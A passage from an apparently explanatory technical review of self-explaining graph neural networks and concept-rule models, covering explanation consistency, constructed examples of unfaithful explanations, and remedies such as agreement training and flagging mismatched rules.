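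In tests of four designs on four datasets, the correction brought the explanations closer to the reference explanations in all 16 cases, by up to 3.9 points of ROC AUC. It required only 4% to 6% more computation. This is encouraging evidence that disagreement can identify errors, although these errors were in the explanations, not the predicted classes. The effect on faithfulness was mixed, so the corrected explanations may look better to an expert without describing the network's decision more accurately.

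Explanations can also change when a network is retrained. In *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2025) report that networks trained with different random seeds give inconsistent explanations, which they attribute to weak pressure to keep explanations short. By analogy, even if the two heads of one UCR model agree, a retrained model might not produce the same rules.

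Passing such a consistency test also proves little, as *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) shows with a constructed example. The task is to decide whether a graph has more blue nodes than red. Each graph also contains one green node and one violet node, which are irrelevant to the task. One part of the network counts the red and blue nodes, then presents the violet node as the explanation if blue is in the majority and the green node otherwise. The other part reads the colour of that node and outputs the class.

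A network can classify every graph correctly but give useless explanations. For example, each explanation might consist of a node that appears in every graph and leave out the count that determined the answer. Azzolin and colleagues prove that several popular designs can reach the best possible accuracy while giving such explanations. They also report that these explanations can emerge unintentionally, and that most existing tests of faithfulness can miss them.

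A small addition would make this network pass the second-pass test too. If the first part returns the violet node whenever it receives only that node, and does the same for green, the explanation and the class stay the same on a second pass. UCR's heads could fail in a similar way by sharing meaningless rules, since the network would then determine the class before evaluating any rule.

### Remedies and their costs

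The simplest remedy is to predict only with the global head and show only the rule it selects, so that the prediction comes from the verified rulebook. On MNIST-addition, this lowers accuracy by about two percentage points. But a user who wants only a global head has little reason to train UCR, because CMR was more accurate than UCR's global head. UCR's main remaining advantage would be simpler training.

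CMR and H-CMR avoid the conflict by using a single set of rules. Users can check CMR's rules at any time during training, according to Debot and colleagues, and *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* extends formal verification to the rules for concepts. However, a neural selector still decides which rule applies. The local and global rules also match automatically, so comparing them cannot reveal a problem.

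Another option is to let both kinds of explanation contribute to the prediction. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) combines a readable rule extractor with a self-explaining graph network, and the model uses both when the task benefits. The paper reports that even a simple version finds short rules and performs as well as or better than widely used self-explaining networks. When both parts contribute, neither explanation can mislead by describing a part that had no effect on the prediction. However, a reader then needs both explanations and needs to know how the model combined them.

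A developer who wants to keep both of UCR's heads can train them to agree more closely by raising β, the weight on the penalty for distance between the local embedding and the rulebook. This helps only if the rulebook is good. With two rules per sum, the global head was usually wrong, and a local head that always used the same rules would do no better. Penalising differences between the decoded role probabilities instead of the embeddings would be more direct but still wouldn't guarantee a match on new inputs.

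In *Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, Tai, Zhong and colleagues train graph networks for agreement in a separate stage. They first train the network normally, then freeze its encoder and adjust the remaining parts to reduce the difference between the first and second explanations. They report that this improves the explanations. A similar second stage for UCR could freeze the concept encoder, so that training for agreement would not change what the concepts mean. It would add training time, and the two heads could still agree on a bad rule.

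The last option is to leave the network as it is and flag inputs for which the rules differ. On MNIST-addition, flagging any mismatch among the 19 pairs of rules would be nearly useless. About 26% of the pairs for false labels differ, so at least about 26% of inputs have a mismatch. The local head is wrong on only 2.2% of inputs, so even if the flag caught every error, at most about one in twelve flagged inputs would be an error.

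Flagging a prediction only when the rules for the predicted sum differ would cause far fewer false alarms, since the rules for true labels differ in only about 1% of cases. Debot and Marra did not test whether mismatched rules coincide with wrong predictions, so it is unclear how many errors this flag would catch. A flag for different answers is more reliable in one respect, because when the heads give different sums, at least one of them is wrong. But both flags can miss misread digits, because the two heads use the same encoder and can make the same mistake.
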